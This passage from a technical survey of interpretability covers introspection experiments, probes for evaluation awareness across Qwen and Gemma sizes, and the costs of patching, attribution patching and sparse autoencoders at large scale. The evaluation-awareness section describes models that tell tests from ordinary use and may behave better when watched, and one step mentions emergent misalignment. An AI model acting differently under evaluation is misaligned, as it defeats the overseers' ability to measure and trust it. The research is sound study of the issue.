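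The same work suggests that training matters at least as much as size. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B answers yes about as often with an injection as without one (42% of trials), so its answers don't show whether an injection occurred. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false positives nearly disappear only after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Training on good answers alone does not have this effect. In the post-trained Gemma model, removing the direction in activation space associated with refusing requests raises detection from 11% to 64% and false positives from 0% to 7%.

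Gemma's circuit is a good hypothesis about Claude, but nobody outside Anthropic can patch Claude to test it. Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, detects more injections than Gemma, even when it must answer in a rigid format that suppresses detection in Gemma. Gemma therefore shows a weaker and more fragile version of the behaviour.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better during the test than afterwards. Researchers look for this *evaluation awareness* by training a probe to separate activations on test prompts from those on prompts typical of ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such probes work better in larger models and describes the increase as a power law. But three of the four model families in the main analysis contributed only one or two sizes.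 The researchers also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing signs that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the test with more sizes per family and included Qwen. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how often the model classified the prompt correctly when asked directly.

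| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Position of that layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
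| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |

With 400 test prompts, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.025, so the decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be sampling noise, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test questions and found no sign of it. A larger model therefore doesn't always have a stronger signal, at least within these two families.

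The third column shows that details found in a small model may not hold in a larger one. A researcher who found the signal near the end of Qwen 2.5 3B and looked only there in the 32B model would miss its strongest form, which is in the first few layers. Manek suggests that the smaller models may rely on surface cues that take many layers to process, while larger ones represent the whole context earlier. This is speculative, since a probe shows only where the information is easy to read out. A strong signal also doesn't mean the model will answer well when asked, as the second and fourth columns often don't match.

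Researchers can study this signal without very large models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six of its open-weight models, which have 7 to 49 billion parameters. Among the Gemma 2 models Manek studied, the smallest is the best one to study because it has the strongest signal and the most accurate answers.

### Are the parts of a larger model harder to understand?

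Even when a behaviour exists only in a large model, that model's components might be no harder to understand than a small model's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested this for nine image models, using experiments like those psychologists use to study perception to measure how interpretable the models were under the two most common methods. Neither model size nor training dataset size made a difference. The newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones, probably because of something other than size.

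The same test is harder to run on language models. Researchers can have a second language model describe each neuron from the texts that activate it most, but Naseem warns that such descriptions are difficult to validate. If the descriptions were worse for a larger model, the reason might be that its neurons are less clear, or that the model writing the descriptions is too weak to recognise what the neurons respond to.

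Other results are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that vocabulary directions overlap less in wider models, which should make some features easier to separate. But Tigges and colleagues found that larger models' circuits have more components. Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads are easy to describe on ordinary questions but hard to describe on unusual ones, much like the heads in GPT-2 small.

Larger models have more parts to explain. Chinchilla has 33 times as many attention heads and MLPs in total as GPT-2 small. If each MLP has the usual four times as many neurons as the model's width of 8,192, Chinchilla has about 2.6 million neurons, 71 times as many as GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP as a single component, and they acknowledge that this hides which of its neurons are responsible for its effect. Their analysis was also labour-intensive, which they give as a reason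 to automate such studies. A larger model can therefore take much more work to explain even if its individual neurons are no harder to understand.

### When a small model is enough

A small model is enough if it reliably shows the behaviour and if the explanation found in it predicts what happens when researchers intervene in the larger model. Both conditions can be checked:

1. Measure the behaviour in both models, with a control. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated ones. Before comparing circuits, the researchers collected 1,344 answers to questions outside the training subject from each of three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. In the introspection experiments, the trials without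 an injection are the control.
2. If the small model fails, try other prompts and look at the probabilities of its answers before ruling it out. If these don't change with the correct answer either, as in Chinchilla 7B, use a larger model.
3. Find the mechanism in the small model and look for components with the same roles in the larger one. Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if it passed a test of its supposed function and removing it hurt performance. Then patch or remove these components and compare the effect with the prediction.
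4. Repeat the test on altered prompts, such as questions with new labels. An explanation can pass on the original prompts in both models and still be incomplete in both.

The third step needs access to the larger model's activations, but it takes far fewer runs than searching that model from scratch. Without this step, the explanation applies only to the small model. A successful check supports a claim about the procedure, such as "find the repeated name and suppress it", but not the assumption that the larger model uses the same layer, heads or number of components.

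## What does it cost to run experiments on a large model's internals?

To check whether an explanation found in a small model holds in a large one, a researcher must run the large model and access its activations. The first obstacle is memory. A GPU, the kind of processor that runs nearly all large language models, works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so the researcher needs enough GPUs to hold every parameter to test even one prompt. The table uses GPUs with 80 GB of memory, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite as an example of high-end equipment for a research lab.

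| Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each | 80 GB GPUs needed | At 1 byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 13 | 7 |

These counts are minimums, because they leave little or no room for activations. GPUs with more memory reduce them roughly in proportion. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for a lab with such GPUs and describe anything larger as a leap in technical complexity.

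### Splitting a model across GPUs

Dividing a model among several GPUs is called *sharding*. *FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to do it. In *tensor parallelism*, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's matrices, and the GPUs have to combine their partial results before the next step. In *pipeline parallelism*, each GPU holds several complete layers and passes the residual stream to the next GPU, so some GPUs are idle while others work. Either way, an experiment that would take a few lines of code on one GPU needs extra code to keep track of which GPU holds what.

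Some experiments take little compute even when the model is sharded. Choi and colleagues split LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, across four GPUs and looked for induction heads with the repeated-sequence test described earlier. They needed only the attention weights from one 100-token sequence, and found candidate heads in the middle layers.

Storing each parameter in fewer bytes reduces the number of GPUs needed, but the rounding slightly changes the model's activations. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on a single machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, each of the eight GPUs would need at least 250 GB of memory.

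### The extra memory for activations and gradients

An ordinary run needs little memory for activations, because the GPU can overwrite most of them once the next layer has used them. An experiment that saves them needs much more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 53,248 neurons per layer. At two bytes per number, saving the residual stream after every layer takes 4.1 MB per token, and saving every neuron's activation takes another 13.4 MB. Saving both for a 1,000-token text therefore takes about 17.5 GB.

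The memory needed to store attention weights grows even faster with text length, because each head compares every token with every other. The model has 128 heads per layer, or 16,128 in total. For a text of 1,000 tokens, storing the full 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights for every head takes 32 GB, and doubling the length of the text quadruples this.

Gradients also need memory. The GPU calculates them by working backwards through the layers and reusing values from the forward run, which it has to keep or compute again. Storing a gradient for every saved activation would double the 17.5 GB to 35 GB. Training also needs a gradient for each parameter, which would take another 810 GB at two bytes each, but a researcher who only wants to know how the output depends on the activations can leave these out.

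### Why patching gets expensive faster than the model grows

Patching takes a separate run for each component, so testing every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs for each pair of sentences, plus the runs that supply the original activations. The same test on Llama 3.1 405B takes 16,128 runs, and each one uses thousands of times as much compute.

Testing connections between heads takes many more runs. A head can affect only heads in later layers, so there are 9,504 pairs to test in GPT-2 small and 129 million in Llama 3.1 405B. The table uses the rule of 2N FLOPs per token, a 100-token prompt and a machine that runs continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

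| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs | 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOPs |
| Patching every head | 2.4 × 10¹² FLOPs (0.002 seconds) | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs (22 minutes) |
| Patching every pair of heads | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs (0.2 seconds) | 1.0 × 10²² FLOPs (4 months) |

These times are for a single prompt pair. Averaging over 1,000 pairs, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words, would take about 15 days for the heads alone. The actual times would be longer, because GPUs run well below their top speed in practice.

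The general rule follows from N ≈ 12Ld², the parameter count for L layers of width d. Suppose depth grows in proportion to width and every head has the same size s. Then:

- N grows as d³, so d grows as N^(1/3).
- The number of heads is L × d/s, which grows as d², or N^(2/3).
- Each run costs about 2N per token, so patching every head costs N × N^(2/3) = N^(5/3).
- The number of pairs grows as N^(4/3), so patching every pair costs N^(7/3).

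A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has about 4.6 times as many heads. Testing every head takes 46 times as much compute, and testing every pair of heads takes 215 times as much.

The assumptions fit the Llama 3.1 family well. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists a head size of 128 for both the 70B and 405B models. The 70B model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total. The 405B model has 3.15 times as many, close to the 3.2 the rule predicts. The rule works less well between GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 405B. It predicts 283 times as many heads, but the actual ratio is 112, mainly because GPT-2's heads are half the size. For mixture-of-experts models, the compute needed for a run depends on the active parameters, so the exponents don't apply directly.

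The count is much larger for smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron separately at each token position, because a neuron may matter at one word and not at another. Counted this way, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time to explain the model's behaviour on one pair of prompts would take about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 2N rule, or about two-thirds of the roughly 5.9 × 10²³ used to train it.

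A researcher can narrow the search by patching whole layers first and then only the heads in layers that matter, or by patching a head at all positions together before looking at individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested versions of this approach that patch groups of components and search the most influential groups first. These methods assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. If two components in a group have opposite effects, the group may look unimportant and the search may skip both.

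### Estimating every effect at once

*Attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, developed the method while working at Anthropic. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an activation a affects some measure M of the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The first step is to run the model on both sentences and save the activations. The second is a backward pass on one of the sentences, which gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation. The estimated effect of replacing a with its value a′ from the other sentence is

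estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a,

added up over all the numbers that make up the activation.

For example, if a patch would lower an activation from 2.0 to 1.5 and M rises by 0.8 for each unit of that activation, the estimated effect is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. The same three passes give the values needed for every component, and the remaining multiplications take little compute.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. For Llama 3.1 405B, this replaces 16,128 runs, which cuts the compute by a factor of about 4,000. The saving is larger for finer-grained tests. Nanda calculates a factor of about 30,000 for testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would not patch everything one at a time.

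The number of components now hardly affects the compute required, which grows roughly in proportion to N instead of N^(5/3). The number of pairs of components hardly matters either. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy estimate the importance of every connection between components from two forward passes and one backward pass. They report that this method found circuits better than the existing automated methods, which used exact patching.

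Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates, which the researcher then checks by actual patching. A false alarm adds only one run, but an important component that gets a low estimate is a bigger problem, since nobody will check it.

### When the estimate is wrong

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a patch can be large. Nanda found that gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect were decent for small components, such as the output of one head, and bad for an entire residual stream. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate can be near zero even for a small component that matters.

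The first is *saturation*. An attention weight barely responds to its score when it is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head puts 99.75% of its weight on one token, whose score is 6 points above the level at which the weight would be 50%. A patch that lowers the score by 8 points reduces the weight to 12%, a change of 0.88. But at the starting point the weight changes by only 0.0025 per point, so the gradient gives an estimate of 0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

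The second is *cancellation*. A component can make the right answer more likely directly but less likely through its effect on later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that effect and 0.01 for the total, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

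### The AtP\* corrections

Kramár and colleagues call their improved method AtP\*. It has one correction for each problem.

To handle saturation, AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example above, it would start from the true change of 0.88. Recalculating the weights for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward runs.

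To handle cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer to remove some of the indirect effects. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A component whose effects cancel in the full model will usually show a large effect in at least one of these passes. Llama 3.1 405B would need 126 extra backward passes, which take about as much compute as 252 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues say that reusing intermediate results can roughly halve this. The compute still grows with both the size of the model and the number of layers, which makes it proportional to N^(4/3) under the assumptions above.

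The AtP\* paper tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each method, the researchers counted the forward runs needed to make the estimates and then verify components in order until they had found the most important ones. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than exhaustive patching or any of the methods that patch groups. The saturation correction helped considerably when the components were queries and keys. The cancellation correction found some important neurons that the other versions had missed, but it needed extra runs at the start, which made it slower on average when there was little to find. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. So the full AtP\* is most useful for single prompts, and the plain method is often enough for studying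 neurons over many prompts.

They patch random groups of the remaining components to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect an estimate may have missed. This takes extra runs, but far fewer than testing each component. They tested models only up to 12 billion parameters, and they caution that the largest models could behave differently.

A third way to deal with saturation is to average the gradient at several points between the two sentences. In the example with the attention weight, averaging at five evenly spaced scores estimates the change as 0.89, close to the true 0.88. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that moves the input embeddings step by step from one sentence to the other, so that each step still scores all the connections together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this version for a large comparison of circuits because patching each component would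 take too much compute.

### How large the remaining errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they averaged the error over the five heads or other components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the full range of true effects. The errors ranged from 7% to 69% overall, with 15% to 22% for choosing between two names and 42% to 69% for recalling facts.

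Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch. The second derivative, the usual measure of how sharply a function bends, was 2 to 66 times as large for the whole network as for the patched component alone, and the two values were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local fixes such as AtP\* can't remove most of the error. However, they didn't include AtP\* in the comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much error it would leave.

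Their own correction adds a second-order term,

estimated effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives for the whole network. A more careful version divides the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
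| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well for the names in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly at all for facts. In Pythia 410M, the one-step version more than doubles the error because the patch is too large for a single step.

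On models with 8 billion parameters or more, the one-step version took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. Averaging gradients separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. For a researcher, the most important comparison is with patching each head exactly, which takes only one forward run per head, while Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for each head they correct. They also had to patch the heads exactly to measure the errors in the table. For single heads, then, it probably takes less compute to use the estimates to choose candidates and patch those exactly, as both Nanda and Kramár et al. suggest. Zhang and Wang's score for flagging unreliable estimates can still help choose the candidates. For example, one head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by attribution patching, and the score flagged its estimate as unreliable.

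In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact patching to correct attribution patching's estimates as well as to check them. On a single prompt, many estimates are wrong in the same direction, so they patch a small sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. They also report gains on a model with 32 billion parameters.

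Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of the heads' average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. The team projects that it would take up to a few thousand prompts for these corrections to save as much computation as learning them uses, so they suit long studies of one task better than brief studies of many.

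### Reading activations from a trillion-parameter model

Patching tests many components on a few prompts, whereas training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from one place in the model for a huge amount of text. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes saving the residual stream at a single layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia.

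The saved activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. Storage grows with the amount of text, the width of the model and the number of layers saved. Without compression, the same number of tokens would take 98 TB for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B and over 12,000 TB for all 126 layers. Small models need less storage partly because they are narrower and partly because, according to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful autoencoder for them.

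A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second while saving the activations. Ten such machines finished in

3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds,

or just under six hours. That is about 480 GPU-hours. Every dollar in the hourly price of a GPU adds about $480, so at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour the job would cost about $1,400. This covers only the final run, without storage, failed attempts or the engineers' time.

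Goodfire contrasts this with a naive speed of 100 tokens a second, at which it says the job would take over a year, though the arithmetic gives 347 days. A fairer comparison is with the company's estimate that a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same ten machines. That would use about 13,400 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at the assumed price. The engineering therefore made the job about 28 times cheaper, and it saves a similar amount each time the company repeats a job of this size.

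### Why fast software makes activations hard to save

Goodfire got this speed from an *inference server*, software designed to answer as many requests as possible on a given set of GPUs. The company chose an open-source one called SGLang and changed it to save activations. The usual research method is to attach a *hook*, a short piece of code that copies or changes an activation whenever the model computes it. On an inference server, several features interfere with this:

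- **Continuous batching.** The server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list to keep the GPUs busy. An activation copied from that list carries no label for the text it came from.
- **Chunked prefill.** The server cuts long texts into pieces and processes them at different times, so someone has to put one document's activations back together.
- **Tensor parallelism.** Each GPU computes only part of a layer's result. A hook in the wrong place saves eight incomplete pieces, or eight copies of the same thing.
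- **CUDA graphs.** The server records a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replays it to save time, which makes it difficult to insert a hook that runs only under certain conditions.

Goodfire avoided two of these problems. It saved the residual stream right after the GPUs' shares of the MLP output were combined, when the complete vector was available. It also did not use CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up text generation, where the model writes one token at a time. Goodfire prepared its texts in advance, so the model only had to read them, and it can read many tokens at once.

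Moving activations off the GPU is another bottleneck. Choi and colleagues measured it on a simulated network of 32 layers with a width of 4,096, spread over four GPUs, with a hook on every layer:

| What the hooks did | Time per step |
|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.12 seconds |
| Assembled each full activation from the four GPUs | 0.40 seconds |
| Also copied it to the computer's main memory | 6.07 seconds |
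| Same, using memory reserved for fast transfers | 2.63 seconds |

Copying every activation in the most direct way made the model almost 50 times slower. To keep the model from waiting for these transfers, Goodfire had the GPU make a quick copy in its own memory and continue with the next layer while a separate process moved the copy to main memory. Another process sorted the activations by text, compressed them and wrote them to disk. At 14,000 tokens a second and 11 KB per token, each machine has to write about 150 MB every second.

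Goodfire later built on the same system to steer the model by changing its activations during its reasoning. Much of the engineering therefore carries over to other experiments on the same model, though some of it may have to be redone for a new model design or a different server.

### Entry costs and running costs

A researcher must pay most of the hardware and engineering costs to run even one experiment. Holding Llama 3.1 405B in memory takes the same number of GPUs whether the researcher wants to patch one head on one prompt or thousands. The single-prompt run takes less than a tenth of a second on the idealised machine above. But renting eleven GPUs for an eight-hour day of writing and debugging code uses 88 GPU-hours, which costs $264 at the assumed price, even if the GPUs are idle most of the time. This waste is the main argument for letting several researchers share one running copy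 of a model.

Other costs grow with each experiment:

| Experiment | What its cost grows with |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | Prompts × components tested × cost of one run |
| Attribution patching | Prompts × cost of about four runs |
| AtP\* with both corrections | Prompts × layers × cost of one backward pass |
| Saving activations | Tokens × cost of running the model on one token |
| Storing activations | Tokens × width × layers saved |

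Attribution patching reduces the computing needed, which leaves hardware and engineering as the main costs. Exactly patching every head in a very large model over many prompts can take more computing than a small lab can afford. If researchers instead estimate every head's effect and run exact checks on only the 100 strongest candidates, for example, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 104 runs per prompt pair instead of 16,128. On the idealised machine, 1,000 pairs then take a little over two hours instead of 15 days. The researchers still need at least eleven GPUs to hold the model at two bytes per parameter, and someone who can make the hooks work across all of them.

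## What does it cost to break a large model's activations into labelled features?

Patching can show that an attention head or a layer matters, but it doesn't show which concepts the activations there represent. To find out, researchers train a dictionary of features on a large sample of activations and have another language model write a label for each feature. They can then study how the labelled features interact. These steps all get more expensive as models grow, but not at the same rate.

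### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector x of length d, such as the residual stream at one token, and calculates how active each of M features is, where M is much larger than d. It then tries to rebuild x from the few features that are active. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

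f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and the function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy x almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, and nobody could make sense of the result.

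Teams use different versions of σ. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the k largest entries of f, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

The expansion factor e is M/d. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, and one of Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs for it has 131,072 features, so that SAE's expansion factor is about 37. If 100 features are active at a token, the SAE represents 3,584 hard-to-interpret numbers with 100 numbers that can each have a label.

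### The cost as a share of pretraining

An SAE has two matrices of d × ed numbers, or 2ed² parameters. Training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, which comes to 12ed². Training one SAE on the residual stream after each of L layers therefore takes 12eLd² FLOPs per token. Since N ≈ 12Ld², this is simply eN. Running the model to produce the activations adds 2N. Pretraining takes 6N per token, so if the SAEs see T tokens and the model saw D tokens in pretraining, the SAEs' share of the pretraining compute is

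(e + 2)/6 × T/D.

The size of the model cancels out. A dictionary for a larger model takes a larger share of pretraining only if it needs a higher expansion factor, or more tokens relative to pretraining. (In a mixture-of-experts model, N is much larger than 12Ld² because of the experts, so the SAEs take up a smaller share of the total.)

The share can still vary widely. The table assumes a model pretrained on 8 trillion tokens. The number of tokens used to train the dictionary grows with the dictionary's size, as Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4, except in the second row, where it stays fixed.

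| Expansion factor | Tokens used to train the SAEs | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 billion | 0.6% |
| 320 | 8 billion | 5% |
| 320 | 36 billion | 24% |
| 3,200 | 160 billion | 1,065% |

Training a full set of SAEs is a minor expense for the company that trained the model if the expansion factor is 32, but at 3,200 it would take over ten times as much compute as training the model itself. Whether dictionaries will remain affordable depends on whether larger models need larger expansion factors, which is an open question.

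### Do larger models need larger dictionaries?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models with the same design. With the number of active features held at 32, SAEs for larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as features were added.

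This shows that M has to grow with the model, but not that e does. If depth grows in proportion to width, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.15 times as wide, so the dictionary can have 2.15 times as many features at the same expansion factor. The SAEs' share of compute rises only if M has to grow faster than the model's width. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so outsiders cannot work out the expansion factor of its SAE.

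Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the error of the GPT-4 SAEs. With 32 active features, it reduces to about

0.199 + 1.49 × M^(−0.163),

where 1 is the error of an SAE that always predicts the average activation.

| Features (M) | Predicted error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.357 | |
| 10 million | 0.308 | 0.049 |
| 100 million | 0.274 | 0.034 |
| 1 billion | 0.250 | 0.023 |
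| Unlimited | 0.199 | |

The last three rows go beyond the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained. Each tenfold increase in the number of features, M, removes about 31% of the error that more features can remove. The number of tokens needed for training to converge grows as about M^0.65, so each tenfold increase takes about 45 times as much compute (10 × 10^0.65). Gao and colleagues expect this exponent to rise eventually, because otherwise each feature in a very large SAE would have almost no examples to learn from.

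According to the formula, a fifth of the variation would also remain unexplained however many features there were. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 lowers this share only to 17.7%. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot describe.

The improvement is also slow outside GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on vectors that represent scientific abstracts and found exponents of 0.12 to 0.18, depending on the number of active features. Gao and colleagues' formula gives 0.13 to 0.19 for 16 to 64 active features.

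An error in the activations matters only if it changes what the model does. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the copy from the 16-million-feature SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. For comparison, cutting Chinchilla's compute to a tenth would raise its loss by about 0.08, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider that measure misleading because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor copy gets a high score.

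### Features that the dictionary wastes or misses

Some of the features that a developer pays to train are "dead", meaning they are never active. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions. Only 7% died in their largest SAE, which they trained with better initial weights and an extra loss term that keeps training dead features.

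Other concepts never get a feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) treats it as established that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and lists measuring how much this matters as an open problem. Dictionaries tend to pick up common concepts first, so someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably need a more expensive dictionary than someone studying common grammar.

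Michaud and colleagues describe how a larger dictionary could fail to help. A model may represent some concepts along several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. An SAE can reduce its loss a little by covering such a shape with more features, each active on a smaller part. If these small gains outweigh the gain from learning a new, rare concept, most of the dictionary's features will cover a few common shapes. In a simulation with one such shape, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts.

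Their mathematical model uses the same power law for the frequency of concepts as the quantization model, with exponent 1 + α. The loss on each shape falls as n^(−β) when n features cover it. If β is less than α, the number of concepts found grows as

M^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

A dictionary ten times as large yields only five times as many concepts if α is 0.5, as in the simulation, and β is 0.05, which is about what they measured on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when they also varied the strength of the activation, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped adding features after about two per dimension. They also did not find many features with nearly identical directions in real SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They leave open whether the problem occurs in practice, though the evidence so far makes the worst case look unlikely.

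### What the two Gemma Scope releases took

To cover whole models instead of single layers, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For Gemma 2 27B, they trained SAEs at only three of the 46 layers. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with over 30 million features in total.

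Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to run the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. It also puts the same compute at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3. By the 6ND rule, training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, so 20% is 6.3 × 10²². Together, the two percentages imply that training Gemma 2 9B took about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

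That share is much higher than the 0.6% in the first row of the earlier table, despite a similar expansion factor, mostly because the team trained more SAEs. One SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, and training it on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Training three for each of the model's 42 layers takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 1.4% of the compute used to pretrain the model. But nobody knows in advance how many active features will be most useful, so the team trained several versions of each SAE with different penalties, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. Five versions of each SAE at this size take 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly half the total compute. The rest went to other dictionary sizes and the other two models. An SAE with a million features takes 16 times as much compute as one with 131,072, because it has eight times as many features and was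 trained on twice as many tokens.

Storing the activations was an even bigger commitment. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 110 terabytes. The whole project saved about 22.5 petabytes. Saving them still made sense because the team reused them for many SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again.

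Reading the activations from disk can slow down training. An SAE has only two layers, so it processes data quickly, and each SAE for Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB of activations per second. The team set up servers that read each batch from disk once and sent it to several training jobs. When data arrived steadily, eight of Google's TPU v3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,072 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes just over a day.

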